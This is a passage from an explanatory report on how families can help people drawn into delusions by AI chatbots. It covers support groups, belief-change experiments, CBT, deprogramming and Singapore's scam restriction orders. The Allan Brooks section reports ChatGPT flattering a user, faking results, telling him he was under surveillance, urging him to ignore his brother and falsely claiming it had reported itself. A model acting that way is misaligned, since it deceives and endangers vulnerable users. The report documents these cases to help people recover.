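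Brisson and Allan Brooks both say the group works best for users who have already begun to doubt. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, had believed for months that he and ChatGPT were teaching AI models to feel empathy. He contacted Brooks after seeing him on television and noticing that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to them both. James joined after recognising himself in a newspaper article about Brooks. No relative had talked either man into joining, so a family might do better to leave such a story where the user will find it than to demand that the user join.

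The evidence for the group comes from people's experience. No trial has compared its members with non-members, and nobody has published figures on how many users joined, recovered or dropped out. People who have started to doubt might recover without the group. Brooks isn't a neutral judge of the project's results, because he now works for it and is suing OpenAI. The moderators say the group doesn't replace professional therapy.

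### What carries over to AI

The advice to support the relative applies best here, because it doesn't depend on what the user is attached to. Listening before arguing probably applies too. LEAP's assumption about the brain is less likely to hold, because many people attached to an AI companion have no psychotic illness. A relative who privately regards a healthy user's opinions as symptoms will probably stop listening.

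CRAFT's rewards and withdrawals need more care when the person has an AI companion. When the wife in the television example leaves the room, her husband loses her company, but with an AI companion he could complain to it at once, and it would probably take his side. Withdrawing affection may therefore push a user towards the chatbot in a way it wouldn't push a drinker towards drink. Until someone tests this, relatives should rely mainly on making time together better. If they do withdraw, it should be from one activity, and they should stay warm otherwise.

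Most of this evidence also comes from relatives who were still in touch with the person. The Swedish trial accepted only parents who had contact with their son or daughter on at least 40% of days. No trial has tested what works for someone like Dex, whose wife had already left him. Short, friendly messages that don't mention the chatbot or ask for a reply seem the safest way to leave the person a way to get back in touch, unless they have asked for no contact.

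Less help is also available to chatbot users than to drinkers, who can go to an alcohol clinic. A chatbot user who accepts help may see a doctor who has never encountered the problem. Clinicians can still treat the insomnia, depression or mania before they have a diagnosis for the rest, and they can listen to relatives even when confidentiality prevents them from saying much in return.

**Unlike alcohol, a chatbot can help write the user's replies.** A user can paste in a wife's message, ask what she really means, and get a long, fluent rebuttal in seconds. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Brooks told Harrison Dupré how hard it is to escape "when you're only relying on the chatbot's direction", and the AI-written posts in the support group's early days show users letting the chatbot argue for them. One user in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted sending an AI-written message,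 so a user who sends a cold reply may later reconsider it.

Relatives can make the user less likely to reply with a chatbot's words by talking in person or on the phone and keeping written messages short. This isn't foolproof, because Nicholls listened to ChatGPT through a headset for most of the day. Accusing the user of sending a chatbot's words will probably start another argument. It seems better to ask, "Which part of that matters most to you?" The user then has to choose, and the relative can answer that part.

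Relatives should also assume that CRAFT or LEAP will come up in the person's conversations with the chatbot, which may describe it as a trick. The charge has some basis, because CRAFT allows relatives to reward and withhold without telling the person, and doing this secretly is close to manipulation. Being open about it is more honest and may also work better. If a husband has already said, "I'm seeing someone to learn how to stop fighting with you", there is much less for the chatbot to expose. Siljeholm and Hammarberg also cite a Danish study in which drinkers were more likely to enter treatment if their relatives had told them about taking part in CRAFT, though those relatives may simply have had better relationships to begin with.

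## Changing what the person believes about the system

Callum's sister avoided arguing about gravity because she needed him to see a nurse that week. But even if he goes back on lithium and starts sleeping, he may return to the theory as long as he believes what the chatbot told him about it, so at some point somebody has to discuss the belief itself. Many psychologists used to think evidence was almost useless against beliefs held this strongly. Experiments since 2024 suggest that evidence can change them, at least in people who agree to hear it.

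### Experiments with conspiracy believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo try to talk Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated how sure they were of it from 0 to 100. The model received these answers and argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

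Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment (effect size 1.15), and by 12.3 points more in the second (effect size 0.79). Treated participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average. The first experiment included a follow-up two months later, when the drop was just as large.

In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper because its authors had found errors in the public data and in how they had screened participants. The main finding nevertheless looks safe. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had already reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and still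 show a fall of about 20%.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the same team then tried to find out why the dialogues work by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| What the AI did, or what participants heard about it | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 10.9 |
| Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
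| Researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. The experiment could have missed smaller differences, because it was likely to detect only those larger than about half the original effect. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of the whole conversation.

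Who presents the evidence doesn't seem to matter much. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a replication with 955 people in which the arguments worked equally well whether participants thought they came from an AI or a human expert. A relative could in principle present the same arguments, but few know enough about number theory or encryption to answer a believer's particular reasons.

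Warmth also made little difference, which is some evidence against the advice to listen before arguing. When the AI tried only to inform, it did much less to build rapport, but participants' belief fell just as far. However, these participants were already reading the AI's messages, whereas Callum's sister needs rapport before he will listen to her.

A weak argument may make someone harder to persuade later. Participants who said that the counterarguments they had heard before were weak changed their minds less than others did. That fits William McGuire's finding that a weak attack on a belief helps people resist a later one, although these participants may just have been harder to persuade already. A brother who only half understands the theory might do better to say so than to improvise a rebuttal.

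### Why affected users may be harder to persuade

Even in these experiments, most people kept their beliefs. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, but about three quarters of the treated participants who started on the "true" side of the scale did not cross to the other side.

The participants were also paid online survey takers. They hadn't known the study was about conspiracy theories, so they weren't seeking to have their minds changed, but they stayed and read the replies. Costello and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few entrenched believers would probably choose to talk to such a chatbot, and that nobody had tested the method on people active in conspiracy groups. Among participants who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, the 2024 effect was only 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). The 2026 study found a difference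 in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

Someone who changes her mind about the moon landings loses an opinion, but a user who changes her mind about her chatbot may also lose a companion, a mission and the explanation she has given her family for the last six months. She can also take the evidence straight back to the chatbot for a rebuttal, while none of the participants had an opponent at home to argue against the evidence for them.

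Her belief may also have no published rebuttal. Experts have spent decades answering claims about the Kennedy assassination, but nobody has written about a theory she and ChatGPT made up in March. The nearest test is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), which ran the dialogues within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, when less evidence was available. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control groups, an effect size of just under 0.4. The dialogues also reduced belief more than a list of known facts did, so answering a person's own reasons helps even when few facts are known.

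Two findings are more encouraging. People who trusted AI more were easier for an AI to persuade, and affected users presumably trust it a lot. Beliefs an AI has just created also seem easy to undo. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. This raised belief by 13.6 points, about as much as the model lowered belief when it argued against them. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, before participants had lost sleep or quit jobs over the belief.

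### Cognitive behavioural therapy for delusions

Psychiatric patients with delusions are a closer match for the most severely affected users. In *cognitive behavioural therapy* (CBT) for delusions, therapist and patient treat the belief as one possible explanation of what the patient has experienced, look for others, and agree on ways to compare them. In 1990, Paul Chadwick and Fergus Lowe described using this approach with six people who had held their delusions for years. They questioned the least important evidence first and the belief itself later, then planned a test with the patient. Five of the six became less convinced. The study was small and had no control group, so it shows only that such beliefs can sometimes weaken.

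Researchers have since run dozens of randomised trials and disagreed about the results. In 2014, Sameer Jauhar and colleagues pooled 33 of them and found an effect size of 0.25 on delusions and hallucinations together. In trials whose assessors didn't know who had received CBT, it was only 0.08, which could be no effect, compared with 0.57 in the others. That difference suggests assessors' hopes produced much of the apparent benefit.

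Defenders of CBT answer that this analysis mixed therapies with different aims. The same year, Mark van der Gaag and colleagues looked only at CBT tailored to the individual patient and found an effect size of 0.36 on delusions. Stephanie Mehl and colleagues (2015) found an effect size of 0.27 compared with usual care, but no clear advantage over other therapies. Standard CBT seems to help a little, and some of the benefit may come from regular time with an attentive person.

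A newer version did better in a trial that Daniel Freeman and colleagues published in 2021. They assigned 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions either to a CBT programme called Feeling Safe or to the same amount of friendly conversation with a therapist. Feeling Safe reduced conviction in the delusions more, with an effect size of 0.86. About half of its patients no longer thought their delusion was probably true, compared with about a third in the other group. Its therapists spent less time disputing evidence than helping patients sleep, worry less and return to places they feared, where they could find out that they were safe.

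Sleep may be the best place to start for another reason. In a 2017 trial with 3,755 students who had insomnia, Freeman's team found that online CBT for sleep slightly reduced paranoia (effect size 0.19), even though the therapy did not cover paranoia. Helping Callum sleep could therefore help with his belief in the theory as well as the mania.

Nobody has run such a trial with people whose delusions involve a chatbot. Most participants in existing trials had a diagnosis such as schizophrenia and were taking medication, and all had agreed to therapy. A therapist working with an affected user would also have to ask what the chatbot says between sessions.

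### Forced deprogramming and voluntary exit counselling

In the 1970s, some American parents hired *deprogrammers* to seize their adult children from high-control groups, hold them in a motel room or a house, and argue with them for days. Ted Patrick, who pioneered the method, thought deprogrammers couldn't wait for consent because these groups had taken away their members' capacity to choose.

Deprogramming often got people to leave their groups. The sociologist David Bromley counted 397 deprogrammings of Unification Church members between 1973 and 1986, and in about 64% of them the member left the church. Michael Langone, a psychologist critical of cults, found a rate of 63% in a 1984 questionnaire for parents.

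Neither figure measures how many people left because of the deprogramming. There was no comparison group, and Eileen Barker's work suggests that most recruits leave such groups on their own within a few years. Parents who had committed a serious crime to get a child home also had reason to call the deprogramming a success.

Failed deprogrammings led to costly lawsuits. In 1991, deprogrammers abducted Jason Scott, an 18-year-old Pentecostal in Washington State, and held him for five days. His mother had hired them. Scott pretended to be persuaded, then ran to the police when they took him out to dinner. A jury awarded him nearly $5 million. The verdict bankrupted the Cult Awareness Network, which had referred his mother to one of the deprogrammers. In Japan, relatives confined Toru Goto, a Unification Church member, for more than 12 years. He never gave up his faith, and he won damages from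 them.

Force may also have harmed the people it freed. In the 1980s, James Lewis and David Bromley surveyed 154 former members of various groups. People whom deprogrammers had held against their will reported the most nightmares, memory loss and similar symptoms. Those who had chosen counselling reported fewer, and those who had left without either reported the fewest. Families may have used force in the worst cases, which would explain some of the difference, but the pattern does not support the idea that force heals people.

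*Exit counselling* replaced deprogramming. The family asks the cult member to spend a few days with a counsellor and often a former member, and the member can leave at any time. They discuss the group's history, documents it hides from recruits, and the methods it uses to influence people. Counsellors have reported high success rates, but they usually count only members who agreed to stay and talk, and no independent study seems to have compared these members with people who received no counselling. The main argument for exit counselling is that it does little damage if it fails.

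Families of AI users should take the same view. Locking up a user's phone and lecturing them all weekend would repeat most of the mistakes of deprogramming, and it would be less likely to work because the user can open the same chatbot on any other device.

### How Allan Brooks stopped believing

Brooks's case is the best documented example of evidence ending a delusional spiral. The spiral began on May 6, 2025, when his son showed him a video about pi. The New York Times investigation, which DT Next carried as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, covers about 300 hours of conversation over three weeks, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

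Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within days they had developed a theory of numbers that change over time, which ChatGPT named chronoarithmics. ChatGPT said the theory had cracked the encryption that protects banks. Its programs had made little headway on real codes, so it had faked the results, and Brooks couldn't read the programs to check.

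The user wrote to security agencies and cryptographers. When almost nobody answered, the chatbot, Lawrence, told him that his findings were too serious for a reply and that an agency was probably watching him. He began checking the school drop-off line for agents.

Brooks sometimes had doubts, but he took them to Lawrence, asking it for a reality check more than 50 times. His friends were no help at first, because the screenshots impressed them too. His older brother told him to snap out of it. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks told Lawrence about this, and it sympathised, listed reasons why he wasn't delusional and advised, "You don't need him to believe you." After that, Brooks played the theory down around his brother.

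He also asked a second AI, Google's Gemini, and its first answer made things worse. Gemini replied that if the theory was viable, his mind was operating at an almost unprecedented level.

Brooks changed his mind because nobody answered his messages and because he asked a better question. Lawrence had told him it had decoded a message from aliens, and he had written to dozens of junior researchers as well as famous ones. He could understand a celebrated astronomer ignoring him, but not everybody. He realised that his earlier questions had been leading, so in a new chat with Gemini on May 24 he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until Lawrence wrote that none of it was true.

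That confession is no more trustworthy than the praise. The chatbot, Lawrence, was still giving Brooks what he asked for when it told him it had reported itself to OpenAI's staff for review. Adler (2025), who had worked on safety at OpenAI, checked with the company and reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT cannot do this.

It's hard to say what sort of belief Gemini ended. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages thought Brooks showed signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's therapist, who met him, didn't think he was psychotic. If the therapist is right, we can learn little from Brooks's recovery about users like Callum.

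Joe Alary, another Ontario man, took longer to change his mind. His chatbot had convinced him that he was close to a grand theory of physics, and he still believed it after the police took him to a psychiatric ward. He then hired programmers to build an interface for his AI companion. When he sent them his work, they saw that he had been saving over the same file every day and that it contained only meaningless pseudo-code. He deleted everything and wept. Alary had chosen the programmers himself, as Brooks had chosen to consult Gemini, and they weren't trying to rescue him.

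### Recognising one's own story

James was still planning to free his chatbot when he read the Times article about Brooks. He told NPR that a few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." Chad Nicholls had the same experience while watching television. Neither man had a theory of numbers, as Brooks did, so nothing in Brooks's story refuted what they believed.

It did change what the chatbot's praise was worth as evidence. In probability terms:

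odds after praise = odds before × (chance of praise if the idea is real ÷ chance of praise if it isn't)

Suppose a user thinks ChatGPT would call a real breakthrough revolutionary 90% of the time and a worthless idea revolutionary 5% of the time. By his estimate, its praise multiplies the odds that his idea is a breakthrough by 18. If he learns that it also praises worthless ideas 90% of the time, the praise no longer changes those odds. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a user can lose his main reason for believing his ideas about physics without giving up any of them. Telling him that chatbots flatter people makes the same point, but less strongly than showing him a stranger's transcript with the particular phrases he thought were meant for him.

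A news story also puts no pressure on him. He can draw the conclusion alone, with no relative there to say "I told you so", and the stranger in the story is usually an ordinary person who got over it. Exit counsellors have used this approach for decades. Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who became an exit counsellor, recommends discussing *other* groups first, since a member can often see the methods clearly in a group he has no reason to defend.

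Recognition sometimes fails completely. In 1959 the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients in a Michigan hospital who each believed he was Christ. Over two years of daily contact, none of them gave up the belief. One decided that the other two were dead and that machines inside them were talking. Rokeach later apologised for the experiment. Some of the users who write to Brooks do something similar when they assure him that his discovery was real. Nobody knows how often recognition works, because people who read his story and went back to their chatbots unconvinced don't give interviews.

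### Testing the chatbot together

Brooks tested his belief alone and nearly got it wrong. A relative could help a willing user test a belief better. This procedure draws on Brooks's case and on CBT, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Ask first, and be open about it.** "I'm doubtful, and I'd like us to check it properly. I'll accept it if I'm wrong." In *Just the Facts*, people who knew that the AI meant to persuade them still changed their minds.
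2. **Choose one claim that could turn out false.** Start with something small. "The code opens this file" will do, but "I'm a genius" won't.
3. **Agree on what each result would mean, and write it down.** Otherwise the chatbot can explain the result away afterwards.
4. **Start from nothing.** Use another company's model, or a chat with memory and history switched off. Describe the claim in a few neutral sentences as somebody else's, and ask how likely it is to be wrong and why. Don't paste in the old conversation.
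5. **Try a decoy.** Invent a theory together that you both know is nonsense, and present it to the original chatbot with the same enthusiasm. If it calls that revolutionary too, its praise means little.
6. **Finish with a check that no chatbot can judge.** For a claim about encryption, a friend can encrypt a sentence with standard software and keep the key. Either the sentence comes back or it doesn't.
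7. **Stop there.** Don't press for an admission. Stay around, because Brooks had suicidal thoughts after his belief collapsed.

The fourth step matters because models tend to continue the story already in a conversation. The Times gave parts of Brooks's conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had, whichever part they were given. Gemini had ended Brooks's belief on May 24 because it received the whole story at once, in a summary without the preceding conversation.

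**A second model may agree with the user even in a new chat.** Brooks's first attempt with Gemini shows how this can happen. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT did not. Developers change their models often, so no brand is a safe choice for long. If the second model does agree, the user will have two chatbots supporting the belief, and a relative who proposed the test will find it hard to object. It's safer to agree beforehand that a chatbot's opinion won't count as proof, and that only the reasons it gives that somebody can check will count.

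One such check for Callum's theory uses Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory accounts for the difference, and a rival theory of gravity should produce the same number. But a chatbot that already has the number can work backwards to it, so a physicist has to read the steps to judge whether this derivation holds, which is a separate question from whether AI can do physics.

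None of this suits someone who hasn't slept for days, is suicidal or thinks the relative is part of the plot. Callum should be sleeping and back in treatment before anybody mentions Mercury.

### Spiritual claims

No experiment will show whether Dex's wife was talking to spirits. If a relative asks another model, its answer will depend on what its training favours, and she can reasonably reply that a spirit needn't speak through every machine. Claims that a chatbot is conscious are nearly as hard to test. Researchers have no agreed method, and the answers of the user's own chatbot and a rival are equally poor evidence, even when they conflict.

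Many people believe in spirits without coming to any harm. A husband who tries to disprove all of his wife's spiritual beliefs will probably fail, because she may have held them long before ChatGPT existed.

Spiritual beliefs often come with ordinary factual claims, though, and those can turn out to be false. A persona may predict an event by a certain date, describe a stranger's past, or promise to keep working while the user sleeps. Lawrence also claimed to work overnight, which ChatGPT could not do. The user may forgive one failure, as Dorothy Martin's followers stayed interested in aliens after the flood didn't come, but several failures are harder to forget when the user has written them down.

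Other people's transcripts can help here too. If a woman thinks that her chatbot, Kael, chose her, she may be troubled to find strangers whose chatbots use the same phrases about mirrors and spirals. She may instead conclude that Kael is speaking to all of them, in which case her relatives gain little by arguing about what Kael is. They can still ask whether she would take the same advice from a human medium, particularly if the advice is to leave her husband or stop her medication.

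## Limiting money, access or an agent's powers against the user's wishes

In April 2025, a 75-year-old woman in Singapore tried to send S$67,000 (about US$52,000) to an unknown account. Her bank raised the alarm, and the police told her daughters. She said that Elon Musk needed the money to save his company. Scammers had been posing as Musk since 2022, using AI to imitate him on video calls, and she had already sent them about S$600,000. The Star's *Elon Musk 'needed' her to save his business* (2026) reports that she refused to believe it was a scam.

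Persuading someone like her can take months, but she can send the money in a minute. At the time, neither the bank nor the police had the legal power to stop her. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act gave the police this power when it took effect that July. Ministers designed the Act for people who insist that nobody is deceiving them, so it's a useful model for thinking about affected users.

### How a restriction order works

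A *restriction order* is a police order requiring banks to block a likely scam victim's transactions without the victim's consent. The officer issuing it must have reason to believe that the person will send or hand money to a scammer, or borrow money for one. The order must also be necessary to protect the person. In LawPlayer's copy of the Act, whether it is necessary depends partly on how long police, relatives or charities would need to put other safeguards in place.

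The police treat the order as a last resort. Sun (2025), in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, gave parliament the example of a man who keeps paying a romance scammer but trusts his sibling. If he agrees to move his money to a joint account that the sibling can watch, the police may not need an order. The director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy, must approve any order. In her closing speech, Sun said officers would consider whether the victim still believes the scammer, is still in contact and has already paid.

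An order under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act blocks outgoing transfers, cash machine use and all credit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). The order goes to the country's seven major retail banks by default, and police can add others. Banks usually freeze the money within hours or a day, though the ministry reports in *Quarterly Scam Losses by Typology from 2023 to 2025* (2025) that the police don't track how long this takes.

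People under an order can ask the police for a fixed sum for living expenses, and for more if they show a bill. They have to ask because the banks can't exempt regular payments such as rent without major changes to their systems. The order also freezes joint accounts, so an uninvolved spouse may need police help to access the money too.

Each order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it up to five times, to a maximum of 180 days, after which it lapses even if the person still intends to pay. The person or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal. The appeal process is the weakest part of the design, because someone whose new partner or investment is genuine could lose control of their money for weeks and, under the Act, can appeal only to the head of the force that froze it.

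### What happened to the people who received orders

By February 15, 2026, the police had issued 12 restriction orders. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), nine were still in force, two had reached the limit, and the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk of paying the scammer. Ten of the 12 people had asked for living expenses, and all ten received them.

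The woman who thought she was helping Musk received the first order on July 10, 2025. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she had kept trying to send money, including from her family's accounts. When the order stopped her, she contacted an estate agent about selling her home. Her husband of 50 years refused to sell, and she asked him for a divorce.

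The police extended the order as far as the law allowed, until January 5, 2026. It stopped the payments but didn't change her belief. In March her daughters said she was still talking to "Musk". But the order protected what remained of the couple's savings, which they needed for her husband's heart surgery that January. It also gave the family time until doctors diagnosed her with psychosis in late 2025, which allowed her daughters to take over her finances under a power of attorney. Without that diagnosis, the family might have had no way to protect her money once the order lapsed.

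A man in his seventies, whom The Star calls Charlie, did change his mind. He had put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app on the advice of a "trading mentor" he had never met. A police officer spent more than two weeks trying to convince him before the police issued an order in November 2025. The order made no sense to Charlie, because the app showed S$80,000 in profits. In January he tried to withdraw the money and couldn't. The order hadn't persuaded him, but it had already stopped him from paying in more.

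Sun had expected five to ten orders a month. The police had issued two by August 21, 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore, and 14 by March 24, 2026. Officers may usually persuade people without an order, or they may be reluctant to use one. Either way, orders reach very few victims. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, and in about 81% of them the victims transferred the money themselves.

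Warnings reach far more people than the orders do. In May and June 2026, police and five banks sent text messages to more than 3,300 customers who seemed at risk, and Fintech News Singapore reports that the joint effort helped stop more than 600 scam attempts. There was no comparison group, so some of those customers might have stopped anyway. The orders also lack a comparison group, and the ministry's answer doesn't cover what happened after the two orders ran out.

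### What the 2026 law adds

Singapore's parliament unanimously passed a second law on September 9, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026). The law barely changes restriction orders, which still apply only to banks, but it requires banks to give the police contact details for everyone who has to be told about an order. In *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Goh (2026) rejected a proposal for partial restrictions, such as a daily spending cap, as unnecessary for now.

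The more important change is a new *account disabling order*, which covers phone lines, online accounts and cryptocurrency as well as banks. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), the police can order a company to disable an account for up to 30 days, with one 30-day extension. They need only suspect that someone has used or will use it for a scam. They can also name people whom the account may not contact. In the Musk case, the police could have used this power to stop the scammers' WhatsApp account from messaging the victim, although the scammers could have opened another account.

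A lower threshold makes mistakes more likely. *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* (2026) calls for the government to publish the number of orders, appeals and errors. Goh said the government would consider publishing statistics on orders and appeals. Until the government publishes these figures, nobody outside it can tell how often the police restrict the wrong person.

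### Other powers to override someone's decision

Banks, courts and doctors have comparable powers, though the proof they need varies a lot.

| Power | Who decides | What they need to establish | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction order (Singapore) | Police | The person will probably pay a scammer, and needs the order for protection | 14 orders by March 2026, with no comparison group |
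| Payment delay (UK) | The bank | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone else | Little on the delay alone |
| Hold on a vulnerable investor's account (US) | The brokerage firm | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer financially | Similar state laws seem to reduce exploitation slightly |
| Family exclusion from casinos (Singapore) | A committee, after a relative applies | Gambling has seriously harmed the family | Mostly families' accounts |
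| Guardianship or power of attorney | A court, or someone the person chose earlier | The person can't make the decision | Few data on outcomes, and some guardians steal |
| Compulsory psychiatric care (England) | Doctors and a specially approved professional | Serious mental disorder, and a risk to the person or others | No benefit in the main trial of compulsory care outside hospital |

**Bank holds.** A bank that can only advise its customers may fail to stop a determined one. In Stomp's *'You feel like you will lose everything'*, a Singaporean identified as Mrs Tan said the banks did their best to stop her withdrawing money for scammers, but she was "very persistent". Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days. That is long enough for a relative to talk to the customer, but probably too short to undo three years of deception.

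American brokerage firms can hold money for longer, starting with 15 business days, if the customer is 65 or older or has an impairment that makes it hard to protect their own interests. They must also ask customers to name a *trusted contact*, someone the firm may alert if it suspects harm. The contact can't move money or veto a payment, and the customer can decline to name anyone. AI platforms have borrowed this idea. Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi compared US states that gave financial firms similar powers at different times, and found that suspected exploitation of older people fell by a few per cent. This evidence is better than Singapore's because states without the laws served as a comparison.

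**Gambling exclusion.** In Singapore, close relatives can ask a committee to ban a gambler from casinos, and the gambler can respond before it makes a lasting order. There is more research on gamblers who ban themselves. In 2000, Robert Ladouceur and colleagues surveyed people excluding themselves from a casino in Quebec. Among those who had done it before, about a third said they had returned to the casino during the ban, and about half had gambled elsewhere. A gambler has less reason to respect a ban his wife obtained than these people had to respect one they wanted. A ban on using a chatbot would also be harder to enforce, because there is no entrance where staff can check who is coming in.

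**Guardianship.** The daughters of the woman in the Musk case used a *lasting power of attorney*, a document that someone signs while they have mental capacity, naming a person to make decisions for them if they lose it. Without one, relatives have to ask a court to appoint someone. Singapore's law, like the English law it resembles, presumes that adults can decide for themselves, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show otherwise. To lack capacity, a person must be unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice, because of an impairment of the mind or brain.

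Many affected users would keep control of their money under this test. The test is rightly demanding, because guardians can do great harm. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people.

English judges have another power that may fit manipulation better, which the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2012. They can protect adults who have mental capacity but are under coercion or undue influence. The case concerned a man accused of bullying his elderly parents, and the orders restricted him rather than them. In principle a judge could restrict a company whose chatbot had similar influence over someone, but that would extend the power well beyond a case about a son living with his parents.

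**Compulsory psychiatric care.** In England, two doctors and an approved professional, often a social worker, can have someone detained for assessment for up to 28 days. The patient can appeal to an independent tribunal, a right Singapore doesn't give people under a restriction order. There are no randomized trials of detention because it would be unethical to detain people at random. In 2013, Tom Burns and colleagues reported a trial that compared longer and shorter forms of compulsory supervision after discharge in 336 patients with psychosis. In both groups, 36% were back in hospital within a year.

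A 2006 review by Christina Katsakou and Stefan Priebe found that between 33% and 81% of patients later thought their forced admission was justified or had helped them. Patients who still resented it may have been less willing to answer, so the true share could be lower. Admission can keep someone like Callum alive and get him treated. It may do little to stop him from talking to the chatbot, since Etienne Brisson's uncle kept talking to AlisS on the ward.

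### Whether manipulation justifies overriding a choice

*Paternalism* means overriding someone's choice for their own good. *Soft* paternalism overrides choices that aren't really the person's own, for example because they rest on a false belief. *Hard* paternalism overrides free and informed choices too.

John Stuart Mill, who opposed hard paternalism, gave the standard example in *On Liberty* (1859). An official sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could pull him back without infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, the official should let him cross. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

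The woman in Singapore was like the person crossing Mill's unsafe bridge. She wanted to help Elon Musk, and didn't know that her payments weren't doing that. The same is true of a user who empties his savings account because a chatbot has falsely told him that his invention works. This holds even if nobody at the company meant to deceive him, because he is still acting on a false belief.

Vera's case is harder because she knew that the man she loved had defrauded her and still planned to send him money. Her plan didn't rest on a false belief about who he was, so a soft paternalist would have to argue that her loneliness, and his use of it, left her unable to choose freely. But loneliness influences plenty of decisions that we leave to people, including whom they marry. The philosopher Joel Feinberg addressed this problem in *Harm to Self* (1986) by treating voluntariness as a matter of degree.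 He argued that the riskier and less reversible an act is, the more voluntary it has to be before others should let the person go ahead.

On Feinberg's view, Ruth can go on paying $20 a month for Walter, her AI companion, even though his goodnight messages are manipulative. If those messages were leading her to sign over her house, somebody should at least make her wait first. But a manipulative message in the chats doesn't prove that the user had no choice. Many people who received one from the companion Jessie just repeated that they were leaving.

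**Hard paternalism can be passed off as soft paternalism.** A relative may reason that nobody in her right mind would give money to a chatbot's cause, so the user can't be in her right mind. That argument would justify blocking any choice that seems foolish enough. Evidence that a choice isn't the user's own has to come from something other than how foolish it seems, such as a factual claim that somebody has checked, messages that press her to act, or a sudden break with what she has always cared about.

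Some philosophers would skip this inquiry. Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people are so bad at pursuing their own goals that the law should sometimes stop them, as it does with seat belts. But freezing one woman's accounts is a heavy burden on her and depends on an official's opinion of her, whereas a seat belt law takes seconds to follow and applies to everyone equally. This difference is a reason to demand proof that she is acting on a deception or can't decide for herself.

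During the debate on the Singapore bill, Hazel Poa, a member of parliament, suggested letting people opt out because the money is theirs. A choice to opt out made years before any scam would deserve respect, but a scammer would tell the victim to opt out. Goh told parliament that scammers already coach victims on what to say to bank staff, and a chatbot could easily coach a user in the same way. Any opt-out would therefore need a long delay before it took effect.

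Restrictions that people choose in advance are easier to justify. Singaporean banks offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. A user who has come out of one delusional spiral could lock their savings while well, so that nobody would have to overrule them if they entered another.

Soft paternalism also supports a time limit, at least at first, because the point of stopping someone is to find out whether they would make the same choice once they understood the facts. Sun gave a more practical reason for the 180-day cap, saying that the police couldn't "handhold the victim indefinitely" and that after six months the responsibility must lie with the individual. But being told the truth for six months doesn't make a person's choice free if they are psychotic or the scammer still writes to them every night. A longer restriction needs a separate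 decision about the person's capacity, preferably by a court.

Some of these interventions aren't paternalistic. The savings in the Musk case came from an account the woman shared with her husband, who needed an operation. Stopping her protected him, which would have been a good reason to intervene even if she had understood what she was doing.

### What can be limited when the manipulator is an AI system

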